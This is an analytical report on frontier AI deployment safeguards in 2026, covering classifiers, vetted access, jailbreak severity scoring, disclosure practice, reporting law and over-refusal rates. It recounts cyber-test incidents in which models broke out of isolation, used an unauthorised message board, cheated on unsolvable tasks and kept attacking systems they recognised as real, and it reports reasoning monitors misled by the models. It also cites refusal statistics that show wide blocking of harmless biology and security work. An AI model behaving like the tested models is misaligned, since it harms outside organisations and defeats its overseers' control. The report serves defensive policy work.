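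Fine-tuning services can also produce copies that don't refuse harmful requests, but they are less risky than publishing a model because the provider keeps the weights, can filter the answers and can delete a customer's copy.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's June 2026 launch is an unusually clear case of access depending on safeguards outside the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic expected them to be about equally well aligned, so safety training can't explain why it released Fable 5 to the public and restricted Mythos 5. The two releases differed in the classifiers around Fable 5 and in who could use Mythos 5.

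Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. The cybersecurity classifiers screen for a broad range of offensive work, including the steps before and after someone exploits a flaw. The biology and chemistry classifiers are broader still. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. Anthropic therefore diverted most biology and chemistry requests at launch, including harmless ones.

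According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8, which answers flagged requests in Anthropic's own app, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones. This claim is too reassuring as a general rule, since Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete more than half of a set of short, mostly simple hacking tasks. Still, an attacker whose request is flagged has at most Opus 4.8's abilities to work with, even if Opus 4.8 doesn't refuse.

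An assessor should therefore judge Fable 5 in two parts. The worst case is Opus 4.8 without its safeguards for requests that the classifiers catch, and Mythos 5 for requests they miss. The weight given to each part depends on how often skilled attackers can get past the classifiers, which Anthropic and outside testers had measured before launch. One outside partner sent harmful cyber requests both directly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The test used only single requests, so its result is less reassuring about long conversations.

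Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and other companies' platforms. This lets it look for attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests, which a classifier checking one conversation might miss.

Mythos 5 went first to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. TechSpot reports that about 150 organisations had received the preview and had used it to find more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Anthropic planned a separate version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on. This is a better design than a single "trusted" setting that turns everything off, because biology researchers have no special need for hacking help.

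Partners should still check exactly which safeguards their model has. The launch announcement describes Mythos 5 as having safeguards lifted in some areas, but the developer documentation, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says the model doesn't include Fable 5's classifiers at all. Access can also change quickly. Anthropic had to suspend both models soon after launch and later restored them.

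### Vetting at OpenAI

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, it planned to expand its vetted access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them.

Individuals verify their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* lists security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research among the approved uses. Members who want a more permissive model must apply for a higher tier, which OpenAI opened first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

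Under the terms for GPT-5.5, OpenAI lets approved defenders do more before its classifiers intervene, but it still restricts requests that could enable real-world harm. Ordinary users face the full classifiers and a model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests. When OpenAI introduced the programme for vetted users with an earlier model, it said they must follow the same usage policies as everyone else. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme in July.

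OpenAI's basic tier removes fewer restrictions than Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5, but for more people. The number of people matters because identity checks can't guarantee that nobody will misuse an account or have it stolen. If the chance of this is 0.1% per account each year, the chance of at least one case in a year is 14% with 150 accounts and 95% with 3,000. A provider running a large programme should expect some accounts to be misused or stolen, and should consider this when deciding what the basic tier can do.

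Vetting also can't prevent accidents. The people who ran cybersecurity tests on AI models in 2026 were professionals with good reasons for the work, but the models still attacked organisations unrelated to the tests.

### The 2026 testing incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity testing. Meta reported a similar case, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards.

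| Tests | Safeguards reduced or off | Internet access the testers intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | Classifiers off, cyber refusals reduced | None directly; models could install software through an internal service | Models broke out and entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Four cases in tests built by an Anthropic partner | Cyber classifiers and the usual monitoring off | None, but a configuration error left it open | Models entered real organisations' systems |
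| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | Cyber safeguards off | Deliberately allowed | The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet |

OpenAI (2026) first attributed its incident to a mix of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), names an internal research model of similar scale as the main cause. OpenAI never meant to release that model, so rules that apply only before a public launch might not have covered it.

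Axios reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. In late May, one OpenAI team had already noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise how much this mattered, and testing resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

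The tests encouraged the behaviour. They included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Instead of giving up, most agents kept looking for another way to get the answer. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI could have judged from the model's full capabilities that it might be able to break out, but estimating how likely it was to try would have required watching how it behaved in training.

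The Anthropic cases are better evidence about safety training, because the models in the first three cases it disclosed still had their safety training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the problem as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

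Anthropic changed its view in September. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and continued anyway. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When investigators reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

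An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but this may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Later training seems to have helped, though Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts what models would do on real systems.

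Anthropic also found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three of the cases it studied closely. This supports treating the public product as lower risk because of its classifiers, but it doesn't support doing the same for a test version that runs without them, even if the two have identical weights.

### Isolating test versions

A team that turns off a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities has to rely on isolation instead. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, and a single mistake there was enough for the isolation to fail. It now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber tests in a hardened environment. By default, this environment should have no outside connection except to the model, and testers should verify this before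 each evaluation.

Other rules aim to give the model less reason to look for a way out. Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, which would have removed a major cause of OpenAI's incident. They should also tell the model which systems it may use. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "you do not have internet access" becomes false if someone has left a connection open.

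Anthropic wants testers to monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. But monitors can fail. When Anthropic tried new ones that read models' written reasoning afterwards, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. A block on network traffic can't be misled by a model's reasoning, so it is a better first line of defence.

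For tests that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope. If they can't, a realistic result is probably not worth the risk to strangers whose systems the model might reach.

OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and tighter control over access to weights. It also quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some of its training. Similar care makes sense when a developer's own staff use a model in their everyday work, which may happen months before the public can use it. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. It is also preparing rules for outside partners who use Mythos 5, because they too run a very capable model without the cyber safeguards.

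### Running someone else's open-weight model

Most organisations have no frontier model of their own to isolate, and many download one instead. The November House report describes three American companies that chose Chinese models (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding product, on a Moonshot AI model.

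The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Lawfare adds that a company can run them on its own hardware. Hugging Face did this after the July attack, using an open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

By running Qwen as a customer-service assistant, Airbnb probably adds little to the general danger of misuse, because attackers can download Qwen themselves. Airbnb has more reason to worry about what its own copy can access. A useful worst case for a self-hosting company is a model that follows an outsider's instructions as skilfully as it can, using every tool and customer record the company has given it access to.

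Some evidence suggests that this matters more with certain models. CNAS (2026) reported in June that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. A company's own accident rate also depends on how often such instructions reach its agents. CNAS (2026) wrote in August that one DeepSeek model had complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in US government tests, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. But FAR.AI had found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused harmful requests when asked directly, so results evidently depend on the model and the test.

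A self-hosting company has to supply the classifiers, logs and monitoring that a hosted service would provide, and watch for newly discovered weaknesses itself. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. That saves money, but it means no developer has a contractual duty to warn them of a flaw or fix it.

The company therefore needs to be able to replace the model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, though it could replace most of its others almost immediately. During those six months, it would have to manage any serious flaw with filters and tighter permissions, or turn the feature off.

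Buyers of finished products may not know which model they are relying on. Anysphere's use of Moonshot's model became public only after an independent developer identified it. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models behind a product, which would help buyers find the relevant safety tests. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. That proposal is mainly about security and dependence on China. A company that hosts an American open-weight model itself would still have to build the same safeguards.

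CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) gives companies some help with this. The US National Security Agency published it with partner agencies in five countries for organisations running AI systems that others have built. It concentrates on keeping those systems secure and available, so a company with a well-secured server still has to find out how the model on it behaves.

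### What a hosted customer can rely on

A company that builds on a hosted model can reasonably rely on the provider to ban accounts, repair classifiers and search for misuse across customers. It may count these protections in its risk assessment if outsiders have tested them and the provider confirms that they apply to the version and type of access the company is buying. If the provider has vetted the company and lifted the safeguards for it, the company is in much the same position as one that hosts its own model, and it needs its own monitoring and isolation.

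Deployers still have work to do even when a model has full safeguards. In its documentation, Anthropic tells companies moving to Fable 5 to plan for blocked requests, retries on another Claude model, and new billing rules. A product can cause new problems if it treats a blocked request as a crash or a completed task.

The provider also can't know what counts as a mistake in each customer's business. Its classifiers may stop an agent from writing ransomware but still let it refund the wrong person, so the customer still has to set permissions and test for accidents.

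## How should a deployer respond when a safeguard fails?

A jailbreak report shows that at least one request got past a model's safeguards. The provider then has to decide how much else might get through and how quickly to act. One rule is to treat any bypass as exposing everything the model can do, which applies the strict view to incidents. The other is to grade the bypass by what it released.

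Suppose a jailbreak gets a model that is good at hacking to point out a software flaw that a free scanner also finds. The provider would shut the model down under the first rule, but under the second it would fix the safeguard and keep the model running.

A provider can't consistently withdraw models for being jailbroken, because every model can be jailbroken and it would have to withdraw them all. But grading a failure can underestimate it, because the first report covers only what the finder tried. For example, a grade based on the UK AI Security Institute's first afternoon with Claude Fable 5 would have missed the agent tasks that the institute's testers sometimes got to work about two days later.

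### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government and Anthropic came close to applying these two rules to the same bypass in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

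RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, writes that Amazon reportedly shared its findings with the Trump administration, and that this raised concern in the White House about China gaining access to the model. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

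Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Companies that had built on Fable 5 got almost no warning. Vercel gives software developers access to many companies' models through one service. It suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it didn't know if or when the model would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

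On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The public had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access for almost three weeks.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

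### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic said from the start that the bypass was narrow. In its 12 June statement, it wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also argued that recalling models for bypasses like this would essentially stop every leading company from releasing new models.

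Later tests supported much of this. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether eight other models could write the exploit code, and all of them could, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these findings are right, an attacker gained very little from the results in Amazon's report.

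Officials saw it differently, and CNAS reports that the administration described the source of the jailbreak as a "highly credible trusted partner". It adds that researchers at several other companies had also reportedly jailbroken Fable 5, and that the directive came after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. But only three days passed between the launch and the directive, so Anthropic had at most that long to receive the report, reproduce the bypass and train a fix.

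The comparison with weaker models is the best public evidence on either side, but it has gaps. It covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and a more persistent attacker may have been able to get more with the same technique. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't explain how the comparison was run. A weaker model might easily find a flaw when pointed to the right file but miss it when searching a whole codebase.

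Anthropic's first statement did not mention the exploit code either. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the model's classifiers should stop, which includes exploit development. So the bypass released something Anthropic meant to block, even though other models could produce it. Anthropic's description of the released behaviour as routine defensive work is fair for the vulnerability finding but a little generous for the exploit.

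It is still unclear when Anthropic first learned of the bypass, whether officials asked for a fix before they issued the directive, and whether the other companies had found the same technique. The government's reasons are also unclear, since Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The decision to lift the controls does not show who was right, because officials might have decided either that the new classifier solved a real problem or that the problem had been small all along.

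On the public evidence, Anthropic probably had the better argument about this bypass. But officials had an alarming report and no agreed way to assess it, so they had little reason to accept the developer's word.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic responded by drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The think tank CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic announced the idea, and three of them match those in CJS fairly closely.

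| Anthropic's axis | Low score | High score | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at expert level, or a large speed-up for experts | Unlocks |
| Breadth of capability gain | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | None |
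| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public | Diffusion |

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

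Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. The draft gives three examples of reasons to raise it: one output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known weaknesses. The ban on lowering the level stops a company from revising a high result downward, but the company can still choose low scores on the four axes.

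Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is logging software that a huge number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and could let an attacker run code on a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The technique might have scored zero for breadth if it worked only on this one flaw, but assessors could still have raised the final level, because a new and critical flaw in widely used software is one of the draft's examples of a dangerous output.

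If someone jailbreaks a current model and gets the same answer, the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero. The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent the lower score here, since it limits an assessor's discretion within one assessment, and a new assessment starts from the tools available at the time.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain by this method. A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to find flaws no other model could find would score much higher, even if the request looked identical. A provider therefore has to keep checking what other models can do, because a grade from June may be wrong by December. As with any marginal comparison, one company's release of a dangerous, poorly guarded model makes jailbreaks of other companies' models look less severe.

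The draft resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the draft with CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC uses a decision tree to recommend what to do about it. Security teams needed both because they couldn't decide what to fix first from a severity score alone.

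CJS combines severity and likelihood in one total, so a jailbreak that gives experts serious help but is hard to use could score the same as an easy one that gives little help. The two cases need different responses. For the hard one, a provider might have time to build a careful fix while keeping the details secret. Publishing all four scores alongside the level would preserve the distinction.

CNAS's remaining axis, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one question, a longer conversation or an agent's long task. CJS has no separate score for depth, although depth would have described the UK institute's findings on Fable 5 well. CNAS's axes cover any kind of dangerous content, while CJS covers only cybersecurity.

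A larger difference is that CNAS wants the government to do the grading. CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a standing process for receiving reports, reproducing each attack and its variants, testing them on other companies' models and assessing the risk. The government would then choose a response that matches the risk, from asking for a repair to restricting access to verified users or cutting off public access. It could also help protect the systems that attackers would probably target.

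In November the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI companies, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating is based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's. The Forum's involvement matters mainly because it could bring OpenAI and Meta into a system that began with Anthropic and its partners. But SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and DeepSeek are not members, and their models had some of the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests.

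### Grading and reporting by outsiders

A shared scale doesn't help much if developers apply it to their own models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers usually grade their own jailbreaks, often with unpublished criteria. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstand attack, so they have a reason to grade failures leniently. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Gleave reports that developers dispute even FAR.AI's severity ratings and set their own deadlines for repairs.

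Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to report jailbreaks. For chemical, biological and nuclear topics, both companies require researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from discussing even jailbreaks the company has fixed, unless it gives permission. It is also unclear whether researchers who find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies.

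Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a legal complaint form, neither of which lets a researcher describe a jailbreak method properly. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply, though he had included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

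Poor organisation may explain some of this, and so may fear of lawsuits. If a company records a known danger, a court could later use that record to find it negligent. Publishing the jailbreak would get the company's attention, but it would also give the method to anyone who wanted it.

Developers need to keep a working jailbreak secret until they fix it, because making it public before then is dangerous. They are also in the best position to judge how serious it is, since they can see their own logs and compare the jailbroken answers with those of the unrestricted model. Google argues that a programme built for ordinary software flaws doesn't suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields.

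The last reply is the weakest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and Anthropic trained its new classifier in under three weeks, so secrecy is necessary, but only for a while. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company repaired it, though they could warn other affected companies privately, and then published it.

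Developers have better information, which is a good reason for them to give the first grade, but someone else should be able to check that grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose public criteria, an appeal to an independent expert, and published totals of how often a company's leadership overrules that expert. They want an independent clearinghouse to be set up later to receive and grade reports, warn every affected developer at once, and enforce a limited period of secrecy. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into that centre's process.

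Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already meets several of these demands. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. But the programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biology or chemistry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber programme is so much more open because of government pressure. Gleave's organisation would benefit from easier publication, but anyone can easily check that the reporting channels are missing.

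Anthropic has also promised to notify the relevant government officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it will begin temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. These promises would have addressed some of CNAS's criticism in June, but Anthropic still makes the first decision about what is severe.

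### Legal duties to report incidents

The law requires reports of some incidents, mostly those in which a model has already done harm or escaped its developer's control. These are the main rules for developers of the most advanced models as of December 2026.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; for companies that follow the Code of Practice, a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
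| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours |

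European developers and American companies that sell their models in the EU report to the European Commission's AI Office. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, they will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

The Amazon bypass would probably not have required a report under any of these laws, because researchers found it and nobody has described any resulting harm. The EU code comes closest to covering it. Companies that have signed the code must update a model's risk report if they have good reason to think their argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. A universal jailbreak could easily be such a reason, but a narrow one that adds nothing to existing tools might not be.

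The code's deadlines are two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day limit is the most likely to apply to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. A developer working to several deadlines should prepare its first report for the shortest one and correct the report later.

Organisations that only use a model have fewer duties under these laws. In the EU, once the Act's high-risk rules apply, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. Data breach laws also apply if a jailbroken assistant reveals customers' personal information. For anything else, the organisation depends on its contract with the provider, so it should ask for a clause that requires the provider to notify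 it of serious jailbreaks.

### What a hosting developer should do

A hosting developer can combine the two rules by taking temporary precautions and then grading the bypass. If the model can do serious damage, an alarming report justifies temporary limits before anyone has confirmed the details. With a weak model, the developer can test the reported bypass before imposing any limits.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Record the exact model, prompts, classifiers and settings involved, reply to the person who reported the jailbreak, and agree how long both sides will keep it secret.
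2. **Reproduce it and limit the damage.** If it works, tighten the classifier for that subject, send affected requests to a weaker model, or restrict the feature that makes the attack possible. Suspend the whole model only if narrower limits fail, or if the jailbreak may be universal and the model can do catastrophic harm.
3. **Find out how far it goes.** Have experienced red-teamers spend a day or two extending it to harder requests, other subjects and agent tasks. Give weaker models the same task, with the same hints, to measure what the jailbreak adds.
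4. **Search past traffic.** Look for earlier uses before the logs expire. Evidence that attackers have used the jailbreak should raise its priority.
5. **Grade it and tell others.** Publish the scores where that is safe, let an outsider check them, and warn regulators, customers and other developers whose models may have the same weakness.
6. **Repair and retest.** Try the original attack and many variants, and ask the person who found it or a government tester to try again. Measure how many harmless requests the repair blocks as well.
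7. **Correct the risk assessment.** Update the estimated share of attackers who get through, including the time the jailbreak stayed open, and test every later model against it. DeepSeek's failure to do this left an old, public jailbreak working on its next model.

The third step matters most for choosing between the two rules. If skilled people can't extend the bypass beyond what other tools already do, the developer has a good reason to keep the model running. But if they quickly reach the model's most dangerous abilities, it is accurate to treat all of its abilities as exposed.

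### What a customer organisation should do

While the provider investigates, a customer can limit what its own product is able to do.

1. **Find every product that uses the model,** including products from suppliers that may have built it in.
2. **Ask the provider whether the bypass affects your version and type of access.** A repair in the provider's own app may not yet have reached the cloud platform you use.
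3. **Reduce what the model can reach.** Remove access to sensitive records, require a person to approve payments and deletions, and turn off tools that the product can manage without. Start with products that read messages or documents from outsiders.
4. **Check your own logs** for signs of the attack, and tell the provider what you find.
5. **Switch to a substitute if the risk is too high or the provider suspends the model.** Test the substitute in advance on your own tasks.
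6. **Retest before switching back.** A new classifier may block requests that used to work.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows why customers need a substitute ready. Companies that could move to Opus 4.8 had a less capable model for a few weeks, while those with no alternative lost the feature that depended on Fable 5. Opus 4.8 would not have helped if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, so a critical product should also have a substitute from another provider. Greenberg Traurig also advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have helped customers in June only if Anthropic could have applied the same ones itself.

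An organisation running an open-weight model has to do both jobs on its own copy. It can add a filter, install a corrected version or take the copy offline. The original developer can publish a correction, but it can't patch copies that other people have downloaded, and an attacker will keep using the old version. If a published model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the useful responses are mostly outside the model, such as repairing the software flaws it can find and warning the organisations it could help someone attack.

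## What does it cost to assume the worst?

A developer that gives a model's safeguards no credit can lower the risk only by withholding the model or limiting who may use it. Everyone else then loses access, as the public lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026. Most providers instead release the model behind filters that treat doubtful requests as harmful, so users keep most of its abilities but can't use it for some of their ordinary work. There are now good measurements of how often broad filters block harmless work, but hardly any of what people lose when a developer withholds a model.

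### The safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous a request looks, and the provider chooses the score at which to block it. A nurse treating a poisoned patient may ask much the same question as a poisoner, so no threshold cleanly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic sets the threshold low enough to stop some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the filter reaches requests that were probably harmless.

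In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
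| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, responding to an attack | Allow, though some wrongful blocks are likely |

Fable 5 is therefore designed to block professional penetration testers. It sometimes also blocks people who are debugging programs, as a side effect of the margin.

The margin in biology was even wider and covered almost every biology query at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. Those people were much better off with a very widely filtered model than with no model.

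### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. A million requests would include 100 harmful ones, and the filter would stop 99 of them. It would also stop 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 101 for each harmful request it stopped. A blocked request would almost certainly be harmless, even though the filter is right 99% of the time.

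The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 100 were harmful, the same filter would stop only one harmless request for each harmful one.

If the provider widens the margin so that the filter catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones, it will block about one more harmful request and 40,000 more harmless ones out of the same million. Before rounding, that is about 44,000 more wrongful blocks for each extra harmful request stopped.

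Wrongful blocks do more harm when a model works as an agent, because one block can end a long task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of a wrongful block, 18% of harmless tasks will hit at least one. At 5% per step, 64% will.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Wrongful refusals have become rare on older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and more difficult set. Ordinary users will be refused less often than that, because few of their questions are designed to cause mistakes. On a third set, Claude Opus 5 left 23.6% of requests unanswered, and the classifier caused nearly three-quarters of those failures.

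Biologists have a much harder time. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models with matched protein design requests that kept the task the same but changed the target, for example from an ordinary human protein to a bacterial toxin. They also tried 15 plainly harmful requests, five times each.

| Model | Refused: harmless target | Refused: dangerous target, research purpose | Refused: plainly harmful |
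|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Wrongful refusals more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every request about a dangerous target, so Anthropic gained almost nothing on this test. It may have gained some resistance to jailbreaks, which the test didn't measure. The table covers only direct requests. On those, Grok 4.20 appears to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones best, but FAR.AI's attacks easily got past the safeguards of its successor, Grok 4.5.

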